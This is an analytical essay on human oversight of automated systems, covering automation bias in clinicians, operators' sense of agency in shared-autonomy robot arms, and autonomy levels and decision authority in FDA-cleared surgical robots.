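Much of the recent research on automation bias has tested clinicians who receive advice on a screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The supposed AI suggestions were correct for the first ten and wrong for 12 of the other 40. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their share still fell from 82% to 46%.

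Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians wrong AI classifications of how patients would respond to a fictitious treatment. In two experiments, the physicians did not use the available information to override the classifications. In the second, they also failed to realize that the treatment didn't work for anyone.

The evidence on surgeons is less direct. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a study by Leon and colleagues in which surgeons rated language models' answers on 15 complex cardiac cases. After seeing expert answers, the surgeons changed 7.6% of their ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.6% the other way, so they had initially accepted poor reasoning more often than they had rejected good reasoning. But they were judging text, and may behave differently at a console when a robot's next movement looks wrong.

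Other results are more reassuring. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that found none tested experts on tasks from their own work. Three of the nine also did this, and they found much weaker evidence of bias than the other six. Many of the other participants were online workers with little reason to check the advice. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small experiment mostly with nurses, found that participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. It contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI advice of any kind.

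Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making Under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, found a smaller effect than Dratsch and colleagues did. AI advice improved the overall performance of 28 pathology experts, but in 7% of evaluations they abandoned a correct first judgement for a wrong suggestion. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent.

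Published results vary so widely that an assessor can't borrow a figure for automation bias and has to test the robot's own operators. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a suitable measure, which is how often wrong advice overturns a person's correct first judgement. At the bench, operators could choose a vial from the raw video, see the software's choice, and then decide again. If an operator first picks the intact vial and then switches to the cracked one, the software's advice caused the error. If the operator picks the cracked vial from the start, the problem is more likely to be the video or the operator's training.

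### When the software gets better

In an invented example, an arm makes 1,000 grasps, of which 20 are wrong, and the operator catches 12 of those. After an upgrade, two in 1,000 are wrong, but the operator now expects the arm to be right and catches only one wrong grasp in five.

| Per 1,000 grasps | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong grasps | 20 | 2 |
| Caught by the operator | 12 | 0.4 |
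| Slip through | 8 | 1.6 |
| Share caught | 60% | 20% |

The laboratory has a fifth as many accidents as before, but the operator now prevents only one accident in every 2,500 grasps. If all the errors are equally harmful, the laboratory's manager is right to install the upgrade, because rejecting it to keep the operator useful would cause about six more accidents per 1,000 grasps. In Skitka's experiment, the aid similarly made students worse at catching its omissions but better overall.

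The total can be misleading, however, if some errors are much worse than others. Suppose that one of the 20 original errors was lifting the cracked vial and the other 19 were harmless fumbles. The upgrade removes 18 fumbles and leaves one fumble and the cracked vial. Before the upgrade, the operator caught 60% of errors of either kind, and so missed the cracked vial 0.4 times per 1,000 grasps. After the upgrade, the operator misses it 0.8 times, so the only serious accident is twice as common even though accidents overall have fallen by 80%.

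The improvement also depends on the software continuing to work as well as it did in laboratory tests. If new lighting raises the number of errors back to 20 and the operator still catches only 20% of them, the operator misses 16, twice as many as before the upgrade. The operator might become more alert as errors increase, as the constant-reliability group did when its monitoring software stopped, but that group did not recover completely.

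The fall from 60% to 20% is an assumption. Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between software that caught 56% of faults and software that caught 88%, so greater reliability doesn't always make people less watchful. But both systems failed several times an hour. Bainbridge's argument applies more clearly to failures an operator might see once a week.

The manager's reply justifies the upgrade but not continuing to count the operator as a strong safeguard, because 1.6 errors per 1,000 grasps would slip through with the operator watching and two with nobody watching. The inventory should record how often the operator catches an error as well as whether they have the means to stop it. Errors are so rare that measuring the catch rate from ordinary logs would take a very long time, which is the main reason to run trials with seeded faults.

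### Which remedies work

Displaying the software's uncertainty should help operators pay attention when an error is most likely. The robot can also ask for help. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) takes this approach with a surgical robot, because a supervisor who has to decide when to intervene must watch continuously and predict the robot's next action. Most participants in Jiang and colleagues' study preferred a robot that asks for help.

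Evidence that such displays improve performance is mixed. In Gabrecht's studies, participants saw a robot that explained itself as more competent, but neither explanations nor greater transparency improved the team's performance. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Conlon and colleagues in which novices ignored the confidence levels that a robot reported. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes an experiment in which explanations did help. The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. Explanations made radiologists less likely to follow the wrong advice, and less likely to abandon a correct first reading because of it.

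An uncertainty display, like the confidence-based rules for sharing control, doesn't protect against mistakes the software makes with high confidence. An operator who has learned to wait for requests may also watch less between them.

The evidence for training is somewhat better. In a second experiment, Skitka tested 144 students, some alone and some in pairs. Students whose training explained how people over-rely on automated aids followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. They still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions, and the training had no effect on how many unannounced events they missed.

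Experiencing failures may help operators avoid complacency. In the complacency experiments, people stayed alert when the software's reliability kept changing. Bainbridge warned against deliberately making a working system fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. Practicing on a simulator, with faults at varying rates, avoids most of that problem. This seems the most promising remedy for complacency, but the evidence comes from simulated cockpits, and robot operators may respond differently.

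Required confirmations have the weakest support. In Skitka's second experiment, adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference, and neither did telling students they must verify each one or giving them a partner to help monitor the screen. Bainbridge noted that operators who have to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A confirmation gives the operator time, which matters a great deal on an arm that would otherwise act at once, but it doesn't ensure that the operator checks. Lin and colleagues' operators had to confirm each grasp and caught most errors, but the study had no version without confirmations, so we can't tell whether the confirmations helped.

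A better confirmation would require the operator to use the evidence, for example by clicking on a vial in the raw video before the software reveals its choice. The arm could then go to that vial unless the operator changed their mind. Some operators would still switch to a wrong suggestion, as pathologists did in Rosbach and colleagues' study. But the operator would have looked at the vials and made a choice, which pressing "approve" doesn't guarantee.

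None of these measures preserves the operator's skill to take over. To maintain it, Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator. In another experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, 18 young adults switched between manual and automated control every ten minutes, and their manual performance did not get significantly worse. This suggests that short breaks from manual control do little harm, but the experiment did not test the effect of months without practice. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* proposes checking whether trainees can still perform when the guidance is removed. An assessor could do the same at the bench by switching off the assistance halfway through a task with harmless vials and seeing whether the operator can finish it. Operators of more reliable arms will need to practice manual control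 more often, because their daily work will provide so little of it.

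## Comparing the operator's feeling of control with the facts

Operators can feel more or less in control of a robot than they are. Asking them is the easiest way to assess their control, but their answers describe their sense of agency, the psychological term for the experience of causing and controlling an event. People have felt more in control of a moving dot while a computer was ignoring nearly half of their commands, and less in control of a robot arm that stopped whenever they released the joystick. An assessor therefore needs to know what produces the feeling before giving weight to an operator's answer.

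### Where the feeling comes from

The main explanation for the feeling of control is the comparator model, which Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021) set out in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*. The brain predicts what an action will do and compares the prediction with what happens. If the operator pushes the stick to the right and the gripper goes right, the result matches the prediction and the operator feels that they moved the gripper. If the gripper goes left, the feeling weakens.

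This comparison is hard when the video arrives late or the movement is continuous, because the operator can't match each input to its result. People then rely more on other clues, such as how well the task is going. According to a related theory, cue integration, people weight each clue by its reliability.

The operator can't tell from any of these clues what the robot would have done if the operator had wanted something else. On Arm A, the operator steered by a diagram instead of the video, and every movement matched the prediction. The operator would therefore probably have felt fully in control while reaching for a cracked vial.

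### Questionnaires and intentional binding

Researchers usually measure the feeling of control with a questionnaire, on which people rate their agreement with statements such as "I caused that movement." They can also measure it indirectly through intentional binding, which is people's tendency to judge the delay between a deliberate act and its effect as shorter than it was.

*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) used both measures with 13 people in a flight simulator. Avoiding another aircraft took three steps: choosing a new heading, setting it with a scroll wheel, and pressing a button to engage it. Across four conditions, the software did none of these steps, the first, the first two, or all three. A message then reported whether the manoeuvre had worked, and participants estimated how long the message had taken to appear. The true delay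 was 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds. With each step the software took over, participants gave longer estimates and lower ratings of how strongly they had caused the manoeuvre.

In three of the four conditions, a human pressed the final button, much as the operator of the bag robot fired the disruptor. Participants still felt less like the cause when the software had chosen the heading, which they could see on the display. So people can distinguish triggering an action from deciding on it, at least when the software's choice is visible.

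Berberian and colleagues also report that the two measures agreed closely, with an average correlation of −0.84. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each person's correlation used only four points, and any two measures that change steadily with automation will correlate. Later research is less favourable to binding. *Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression* (2024) found no significant correlation between binding and questionnaire scores. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* (2022) cites experiments in which binding was about as strong without any intended action, which suggests that it may reflect a perceived link between cause and effect rather than personal control.

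Binding is also impractical for most robot tasks. Guptasarma and Kennedy (2023) explain in *Considerations for the Control Design of Augmentative Robots* that the method suits single acts such as pressing a key and is hard to adapt to long manipulation tasks. Robotics researchers therefore depend on questionnaires, even though people's answers may be biased.

### Five settings of a robot arm

Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, tested how the feeling of control changes with α, the software's share of the command. Their 24 participants used a joystick to bring a seven-joint arm to a small can of tomato paste. The software blended each participant's joystick direction with the direction straight to the can. It had the correct target from the start, so the study didn't test what people feel when the software moves the arm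 toward the wrong object.

Each participant did five pairs of runs without knowing the value of α. After each pair, they judged which run had given more assistance, then rated four statements about the second run, including one about whether the arm had moved as they intended. Over the five pairs, α in the second run was 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

Ratings on all four statements fell as α rose. The differences between α = 0 and 0.25 and between 0.75 and 1 were not significant, so most of the measurable drop came in the middle of the range. This fits the geometry of blending. When the two commands are at right angles, the arm's direction changes fastest with α in the middle of the range.

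Higher ratings also correlated with longer, less efficient paths (r = 0.52). Collier and colleagues read this as a possible trade-off between feeling in control and performing well. But the correlation pools runs from all five settings of α. Raising α both shortened the paths and lowered the ratings, so the two would correlate across settings even if they were unrelated within each one. Some runs with a high α also had both a nearly ideal path and a rating above neutral.

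Collier's participants could usually notice a difference in α of 0.2 but not one of 0.1. If a manufacturer raised α from 0.3 to 0.7 in four updates of 0.1 each, operators might not notice any of them. The change would be even harder to notice than in the study, because the participants compared two runs back to back, while an operator would have to remember how the arm behaved last month.

In the second half of the study, participants set α themselves with a dial while grasping a thin bottle or lifting a golf ball off a tee. They could turn the dial before or during each of 192 trials, and a screen displayed the current setting, which started at 0.5. In two thirds of the trials, participants didn't change it during the task. The average setting was at or near 0.5 in 54% of trials; in 20% it was around 1, and in about 5% it was 0. Collier and colleagues suspect that the starting value influenced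 participants and that using the dial took too much attention.

An operator who can set α therefore has authority over it but may leave it at the designers' default. The dial results also show that people don't always choose what makes them feel most in control. They chose nearly full assistance about four times as often as none, even though full assistance had produced some of the lowest ratings.

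Participants had some authority despite those low ratings. The arm moved only while they used the joystick, which also set its speed except close to the can. At α = 1, participants couldn't steer at all, but they could stop the arm by letting go. None of the four statements was about stopping. On Zhou and colleagues' arm, letting go of the stick hands full control to the model, so an operator who gave the same low rating there would have much less authority.

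### The disagreement angle

Collier and colleagues propose a way to estimate part of the sense of agency while the robot is working. The disagreement angle is the angle between the direction the operator commands and the direction the robot executes:

θ_d = arctan2(|a_output × a_user|, a_output · a_user)

The first term in the brackets grows as the two directions diverge sideways, and the second is positive when they point roughly the same way. If the operator commands one unit to the right, the software commands one unit forward and α is 0.75, the arm moves 0.25 to the right and 0.75 forward. The angle between the operator's command and the arm's movement is arctan2(0.75, 0.25), or about 72 degrees. In the study, runs with larger average angles tended to have lower agency ratings, as the comparator model predicts.

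For an assessor, the angle has an advantage over α because it measures how far the software actually changed the command. Even with α at 0.9, the angle is zero if the operator's and the software's commands point in the same direction. The angle is also easy to calculate from a log of the operator's commands and the robot's movements.

However, the angle doesn't measure speed. Collier's arm kept the speed the operator had asked for, but many arms don't. Suppose an arm blends speed as well as direction, and α is 0.4. If the operator's and software's commands are equal and opposite, the arm moves in the operator's direction at 20% of the requested speed, and the angle is zero. Averaging the angle can also obscure a brief but important deviation. Suppose the arm follows the operator exactly for ten seconds, then moves at 90 degrees to the command for the last half second, as the gripper closes.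 The average angle is about 4 degrees, even though the software determined what the gripper closed on. An assessor should look at the angle separately for each consequential decision in the inventory.

A small angle doesn't rule out a delegated decision either. On Arm A, the angle would have been zero throughout, because the software influenced the operator's choice before the operator's hand moved.

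### When assistance makes people feel more in control

Other experiments found that assistance can leave the sense of agency intact or increase it. Ueda and colleagues had 60 adults use a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a moving bar. Participants were not told that software was reducing the distance between the cursor and the centre by a set percentage. They felt more in control with a 33% reduction than with no help. Their ratings did not differ significantly from unaided ratings at 66%, 80%, 85% and 90%, and were lower only at 95% and 100%.

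Reducing error by 90% is equivalent to blending the person's position with the correct one at α = 0.9. In Collier and colleagues' study, ratings had already fallen at α = 0.5. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Ueda's participants didn't know they were being helped, and the help visibly improved their tracking, which was the whole task. Collier's participants knew that the amount of assistance varied, and they may not have cared whether the arm took the shortest path to a can.

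But knowledge of the help can't be the whole explanation. Ueda and colleagues report that Inoue, Takeda and Kimura (2017) told participants about the assistance and still found that it increased their sense of agency. *Affective Shared Autonomy*, a robot study with 30 people, gives a more recent example. The software monitored operators' faces, heart signals and arm movements. If it detected distress or fatigue for a full second, it could take over one of two robot arms and choose an object to approach. The operator's commands to that arm then had no effect until the software finished or someone stopped it. Operators reported about as much agency as with manual control. The takeovers were temporary and the other arm remained under manual control, so this result may not extend to a robot that works by itself most of the time.

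*The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2015) provides the clearest case of people feeling in control without having full authority. Seventeen students pressed keys to steer a moving dot into a square. In half of the trials, whenever the dot was heading roughly towards the square, the computer ignored any command that would have turned it away. At response delays of 100, 400 and 700 ms, it ignored about 32%, 44% and 50% of key presses. At the two longer delays, the students reached the square faster with this help and felt more in control. Only one student noticed the pattern of ignored commands. At 100 ms, the help did not change how much control the students reported feeling, probably because they could see what each key press did.

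The students and the computer had the same goal, which was to get the dot into the square. If a student had changed their mind and tried to turn the dot away, the computer would have prevented it. The student would probably have noticed then, but the high ratings up to that point would not have shown that the computer could override them.

The experiment also shows that people can feel less in control without losing authority. The ratings fell as the delay grew, even when the computer carried out every command. An operator using a slow link may therefore report poor control while still being able to pause and choose any vial.

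Delay can be hard to judge from experience. In a 2017 experiment by Wen, Yamashita and Asama (*The influence of performance on action-effect integration in sense of agency*), people noticed a 480 ms delay less often when the computer helped them by ignoring bad commands. An assessor should therefore measure the delay instead of asking operators whether the robot feels slow.

A change that has no effect on the task can still raise people's ratings of their control. In Nakashima and Kumada's *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency* (2022), 24 people pressed a key to stop a moving circle near a goal. The experimenters told them that the system would often stop the circle whatever they did. In those automatic trials, people rated their control at 5.82 out of 10 when the circle didn't react to the key, and at 6.08 when it flashed. When the key did stop the circle,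 they rated their control at 6.80. The flash had a small effect, but even without it, people's ratings were within a point of those for a working key. A console button that lights up when pressed could give an operator a similar false sense of control.

Timing can have a similar effect. *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses* (2025) tested a device that tightens a prosthetic grip when an object starts to slip. The device reduced users' sense of agency, but less when it acted after 400 or 500 ms, about when they would have reacted themselves. With that timing, a few users didn't notice the help and reported high agency, perhaps because they took the device's movement for their own.

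### Users who prefer control to performance

Some people want to keep control even if they do worse. Collier and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Kim and colleagues in which people with spinal cord injuries used an assistive arm for three weeks, either manually or fully automatically. Automatic operation took significantly less effort, but average satisfaction at the end was higher with manual control. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' 2020 study of robot-assisted feeding, users with mobility impairments tended to prefer modes that required more effort and gave them more control. Gopinath and colleagues' participants chose settings that performed worse than the optimal one, even after trying it.

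These preferences can be reasonable. Guptasarma and Kennedy distinguish robots that become part of someone's daily life from those used for a procedure, such as surgery. Someone who eats with a robot arm every day has good reason to value the experience of doing it themselves, while a surgical patient has more interest in what the surgeon can do than in how the controls feel. The preferences also aren't universal, since nearly all of Lin and colleagues' participants preferred supervisory control while the software was reliable.

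The feeling also depends on who else is involved. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 people to rate four versions of a household robot from descriptions. Their statistical model predicts these ratings out of 5:

| Robot | Predicted sense of agency |
|---|---|
| The user drives it remotely | 3.4 |
| It acts by itself after the user has taught it | 2.5 |
| It acts by itself as its manufacturer programmed it | 1.5 |
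| A hired professional drives it remotely | 1.4 |

A third party's involvement lowered the ratings more than the robot's autonomy did. The robot with the lowest rating has no autonomy, and its professional operator may have complete authority over every movement. The householder doesn't have that authority, so an assessor has to check whose sense of agency a questionnaire measured. The predicted rating rose to 2.6 if the householder trusted the professional, although trust gives the householder no more control.

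The rating for the robot that the user taught fits the facts better. Its owner has decided in advance how it should behave and can take over if it does something else, but doesn't steer it. Preferences also varied sensibly with risk. Participants mostly favoured autonomous robots for watering plants, but overwhelmingly ranked the one they would drive themselves first for fetching medicine or preparing a snack for a child with allergies. The participants were all under 35 and came from a university, and none used the robots in the study, so the exact ratings matter less than the effect of a third party.

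### What an assessor can infer

Operators judge their control mainly from how the robot moves and how well the task goes, but their authority depends on what else they could have made it do. Their feeling of control tends to match their authority when the software visibly takes a decision away, as in the flight simulator. The two differ when the operator can't see the software's choice, or when the software's goal happens to match the operator's. They can also differ when the operator's authority doesn't involve steering. For example, a boundary drawn in advance limits the arm but doesn't give the operator any feeling of moving it.

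A low rating is therefore worth investigating. If operators feel less in control after a software update, the assessor should use the log to check the disagreement angle, the delay and any safety filter at the moments they complain about. The operators may have lost some of their power to choose what the robot does, or the video may only be reaching them later.

A high rating is much weaker evidence. It suggests that the robot mostly did what operators expected, but not that they could have overruled it. It helps a little to ask more specific questions than whether operators felt in control, such as whether they could have picked the other vial, stopped the arm before it touched the glass, or kept it out of part of the bench. Operators may still be wrong, since only one of Wen's 17 students noticed the pattern in the ignored commands. The assessor should therefore have them try each action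 while the software is steering the other way.

Some researchers want to raise operators' sense of agency for safety reasons. Nakashima and Kumada suggest that operators who feel in control will stay involved and be more prepared to take over when automation fails. That may be true of assistance that keeps operators steering and watching. It is less plausible for a flash on the screen, which gives them no practice and no information about the software's choice. Designers who add such a feature should have to show that operators catch more errors or take over faster with it, because a higher agency rating alone could mean that operators have become less likely to notice what they can't control.

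## Who decides in surgical robots

Surgical robots include machines that copy a surgeon's hand movements and machines that cut bone while the surgeon watches. In both cases the surgeon is in charge of the operation and may well feel in control of it. An assessor can find out what the surgeon actually decides by filling in the inventory for devices that hospitals already use.

### Forty-nine robots on a five-level scale

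*Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* covers the surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared from 2015 to 2023. The reviewers went through 37,981 records, found 49 robots, and rated the autonomy of each on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Level | Who does what | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Surgeon controls the robot continuously | 42 |
| 2 | Robot carries out a preprogrammed action for one task | 4 |
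| 3 | Robot generates strategies for the individual patient; surgeon selects or revises one | 3 |
| 4 | Robot selects the strategy; surgeon approves it | 0 |
| 5 | Robot operates without a surgeon | 0 |

By the reviewers' count, surgeons steer 86% of the cleared robot models themselves. The figure doesn't measure how many patients each kind of robot operates on.

A robot's level also doesn't indicate how much harm a wrong choice could do. The three robots at level 3 mill bone, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles for transplants. The hair-transplant robot tracks individual follicles and adjusts when the patient moves, so it makes many small choices in a session, but if it chooses a follicle badly, the patient loses a hair. A robot at level 1 may cut beside an artery. The reviewers acknowledge this and call risk "ultimately procedure-specific".

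Only 19 of the 49 robots (39%) had clinical test data. The share was higher for the more autonomous ones: 13 of 42 at level 1, three of four at level 2, and all three at level 3. Most of the others did not need clinical data because 44 of the 49 came through the 510(k) pathway, which lets a manufacturer use non-clinical tests to show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The reviewers warn of "predicate creep", where each device differs only a little from the one before it, but the final device is far more complex than the first.

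The FDA submissions for two of the robots included machine learning. The makers of three more advertised it on their product websites, but the FDA summaries for those robots didn't mention it. The reviewers did not investigate why. The makers may be exaggerating, or the summaries may be incomplete, so an assessor can't treat an FDA summary as a complete list of what the software does. The maker of one of the three, a hair-transplant robot, advertises software that learns new patterns and keeps improving. If that learning happens after the sale, last year's inventory of what the software does may be out of date.

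### The da Vinci and the TSolution One

The da Vinci is the best-known robot at level 1. The surgeon sits at a console, sees inside the patient through a three-dimensional camera, and moves instruments on three or four mechanical arms. Innolitics' *K202968*, a copy of a 2020 FDA record, describes the same arrangement on a version that works through a single incision. The surgeon moves the instruments and the camera with hand controls and foot pedals.

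During a gallbladder removal, the surgeon decides which tissue to grasp and where and when to cut, and stops an instrument by ceasing to move. The software scales down the surgeon's hand movements and filters out tremor. It has no target of its own, so it generates no command to blend with the surgeon's, and α is zero.

The surgeon's authority depends on equipment. Most of the reports the FDA receives about surgical robots concern malfunctions, including mechanical problems and faulty images, according to the FDA's *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*. These reports generally don't involve injuries, but a surgeon who loses the image can't judge anything until it returns. The 2020 record also mentions a network connection for remote technical support. An assessor should ask whether a technician can change any settings through it, and whether the surgeon would know.

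The TSolution One, a level 3 robot, prepares bone for artificial knees and hips. Robots of this kind are older than the da Vinci. *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), an article from the insurer Medmarc, dates the first American use of a surgical robot to a 1992 hip replacement in Sacramento.

In an operation with the TSolution One, planning software first designs a procedure around the patient's anatomy. The surgeon reviews the plan, changes it if necessary and approves it. The surgeon then registers the anatomy, which means matching the plan to the bone's actual position on the table. Finally, the robot mills the bone by itself while the surgeon watches the cutter and a monitor.

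| Choice | da Vinci | TSolution One |
|---|---|---|
| What to remove | Surgeon, cut by cut | Software proposes, surgeon revises and approves |
| Where the anatomy lies | Surgeon, from live video | Surgeon, by registering the bone before milling |
| Path of the tool | Surgeon's hands | Software |
| Response to a surprise | Surgeon can stop, steer away or change the operation | Surgeon can stop the cutter but not steer it |

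A surgeon who approves a plan they were able to judge has decided the shape and position of the cut. The result may even follow the surgeon's choice more closely than it would by hand. The robot is meant to mill bone more accurately than a person can cut it with a saw, and if it does, the bone ends up closer to the shape the surgeon wanted.

A plan that the surgeon has approved can still be misaligned with the bone if the registration is wrong. If the registration were off by 2 degrees (an invented figure), the cutter would be 1.7 mm out of place at 50 mm from the centre of that rotation. The robot would carry out the approved plan exactly, but in slightly the wrong position, and its movements would look normal.

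The surgeon's power to stop the robot helps with a visible error, such as a cutter straying towards a ligament, but not with a registration error that nobody can see. To catch a registration error, the surgeon needs a check before milling starts, such as touching known points on the bone with a probe and comparing them with the screen. Registration and this check should each have a row in the inventory, even though neither involves cutting.

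### Tremor filters, camera control and force limits

A tremor filter constantly changes the surgeon's commands but makes no consequential decisions. It removes fast shaking wherever the instrument is and has no information about which tissue is which, so it can't favour one cut over another.

The TMINI, a hand-held robotic tool for knee surgery from the maker of the TSolution One, is a harder case. It also compensates for movements of the surgeon's hand, but it follows a surgical plan made from a CT scan. A tool that follows a plan can correct towards the planned position even if the surgeon has just seen a reason to depart from it, whereas a tremor filter would let the surgeon move slowly and steadily to the wrong place. The 2024 review puts the TMINI at level 2. An assessor needs to know whether the correction depends on a target and, if so, whether the surgeon can change the target or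 turn the correction off during the operation.

Camera control affects what the surgeon knows, so it can matter as much as control of the scalpel. In ordinary keyhole surgery, an assistant usually holds the camera, and the surgeon has to ask for a different view. In 1993 the FDA cleared its first surgical robot, AESOP, which positioned the camera. Marano and colleagues point out that direct control of the camera may spare the surgeon the delay of asking. In that respect, a surgeon can have more authority with a robot than without one. Marano and colleagues also warn that the extra pedal or mode may interfere with other tasks, and that surgeons absorbed in the picture may miss what is happening in the room.

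The Senhance, a level 2 robot for abdominal and gynaecological surgery, can move the camera automatically or follow the surgeon's eyes. Its maker also advertises software that identifies anatomy and safety hazards in the picture. An automatic camera is convenient if the surgeon can still look anywhere at will, but it can also keep the surgeon from noticing a problem. If the camera follows the instrument tips while a vessel starts to bleed just outside the picture, the software has selected a view that leaves out the bleeding, and the surgeon has no reason to move the camera. Labels on the anatomy are less of a problem as long as the surgeon can still see the tissue underneath, unlike the operator of Arm A, who had only a diagram.

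Force feedback and force limits affect a surgeon's authority differently. Feedback lets surgeons sense how hard they are pulling and leaves the choice of force to them, while a limit can override that choice. The FDA cleared a set of da Vinci instruments with force feedback on 11 March 2026, according to RegDataLab's *510(k) K253986*. As a hypothetical example of a limit, if an instrument can't grip with more than 5 newtons and a surgeon needs 8 to hold a torn vessel closed, the surgeon can't hold it closed with that instrument. Surgeons can plan around a known, fixed limit by keeping another instrument ready. A limit that changes with the software's assessment of the tissue is harder to plan for, and each change could be a decision delegated to the software.

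The same issue arises with instruments that few people would call robots. The American surgeons' society SAGES (2025) cites powered staplers that sense tissue compression and energy devices that respond to the tissue's electrical resistance. An energy device might shut off its power when it calculates that a vessel is sealed. The surgeon can fire it again, but often can't see whether the vessel is sealed. So a da Vinci at level 1 may hold an instrument that automates a more serious judgement than the robot does. SAGES argues that regulators designed the existing device classes for tools with fixed functions. An assessor should list the decisions automated by each instrument as well as those automated by the robotic arm.

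### Why one robot gets several levels

The FDA's *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* describes a robotically-assisted surgical device as "not actually a robot" because it can't perform surgery without direct human control. According to the 2024 review, the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" since 2015 to emphasize that every system it has cleared requires the surgeon's direct and continuous control.

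*Surgery 4.0*, a 2026 article by a group linked to the French surgical academy, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. On its six-level scale, most robotic surgery is at level 1 because the surgeon controls the instruments from a console. But bone milling and laser eye surgery are at level 4, the highest level that still has a surgeon in the loop. In laser eye surgery, the surgeon sets the parameters and fixes the eye in position, then the lasers cut a flap and reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence. The article also cites focused radiation of brain tumours, in which a clinician supervises while the machine treats the tissue. It places pacemakers and implanted defibrillators at level 5 "in all but name", since they sense, decide and act for years with no clinician involved.

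| Device | Scale in the 2024 review | Scale in *Surgery 4.0* |
|---|---|---|
| da Vinci | 1 | 1 |
| AquaBeam, a waterjet for prostate tissue | 2 | Not placed |
| Bone-milling robot such as the TSolution One | 3 | 4 |
| Eye-surgery laser | Not among the devices discussed | 4 |
| Implanted defibrillator | Outside the review | 5 in all but name |

The TSolution One can thus be classed as level 3, level 4, or not autonomous, although everyone agrees on what it does. The 2024 review judges autonomy mainly by who produces the plan, whereas *Surgery 4.0* judges it mainly by whether a hand or a machine alters the tissue.

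Ratings can differ widely for the same robot, such as the AquaBeam, which removes tissue with a robotic waterjet once its treatment map is complete. The 2024 review ranks it below the TSolution One because it doesn't generate its own strategy. By the reasoning in *Surgery 4.0*, however, it would probably join the bone mill at level 4, since the machine does the cutting in both cases.

The FDA's description fits the da Vinci well. It fits the TSolution One only if "control" includes watching a machine that one can stop. The FDA could reasonably say that it does, and that a surgeon who approved the plan and can halt the cutter is in control of the operation. But that surgeon isn't in direct and continuous control of the tool, and anyone who took the phrase literally would misunderstand what the surgeon can do if something unexpected turns up. (The FDA page deals mainly with robots for keyhole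 surgery, so its authors may not have had bone mills in mind.)

*Surgery 4.0* is right that machines already alter tissue without a hand guiding them, but its levels show little about who makes the decisions. An eye laser running an approved sequence makes few choices, perhaps none that matter, because the surgeon made them beforehand. An implanted defibrillator has to judge from the heartbeat whether to give a shock, and nobody can review that judgement in time. The two are one level apart, but only the defibrillator clearly makes a delegated decision. Most patients would want it to, because a doctor couldn't arrive soon enough. The cardiologist keeps the authority to set its limits, and does so by programming the heart rates at which it acts.

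These differences could affect how surgical robots are approved. The FDA regulates all the robots in the 2024 review as moderate-risk devices. The reviewers mention speculation that robots at levels 4 and 5 would count as high-risk, which would make approval slower and more expensive. If regulators tied the approval route to a level, a manufacturer would have good reason to favour a scale on which its bone mill is level 3. The inventory avoids this particular argument, because whether the surgeon can steer the cutter doesn't depend on the level assigned to the robot.

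### Autonomous surgery on soft tissue

Bone and a fixed eye mostly stay in their planned positions, but soft tissue stretches, bleeds and moves with the patient's breathing, so a plan made before surgery soon goes out of date.

In 2022, Hamed Saeidi, Justin Opfermann and colleagues described a robot called STAR that sews two ends of bowel together. The software generated several stitching plans, the operator chose one, and the robot carried it out. The operator also chooses the plan at level 3 of the scale in the 2024 review. The researchers used STAR on live pigs, which they followed for a week, and found that its stitches were more consistent than those of surgeons who sewed by hand or with a teleoperated robot.

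SRT-H, which Ji Woong Kim and colleagues presented in *Science Robotics* in 2025, left more of the choices to software. One neural network uses video to generate the next instruction in ordinary language, and a second turns that instruction into movements of the robot's arms. If the arms end up in a bad position, the first network generates a correction. In tests on eight gallbladders taken from pigs, the robot clipped and cut the duct and artery that connect the gallbladder to the body, completing all 17 steps each time without human intervention.

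Eight successes in eight attempts is impressive for a task this long, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 31%. The organs were also outside the body, so they didn't bleed or move with breathing. The experiment is good evidence that a robot can recover from its own small errors in soft tissue, but much weaker evidence of how it would perform in a living patient.

In the inventory for SRT-H, software generates the options, selects one and triggers the action at every step. The most consequential choice is which tube to cut, since cutting the main bile duct by mistake is one of the most serious errors in this operation. The written instructions help because a supervising surgeon could read them, but an instruction to cut the duct would look the same whether the scissors were around the right tube or the wrong one. The surgeon would also need to see the target on the video,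 and the robot would need to pause before each cut, as suggested for the bag robot's gripper. With those two changes, the surgeon could make every irreversible choice while the robot did all the cutting. The trials measured how well the robot worked alone, so they don't show how reliably a surgeon would catch a wrong target.

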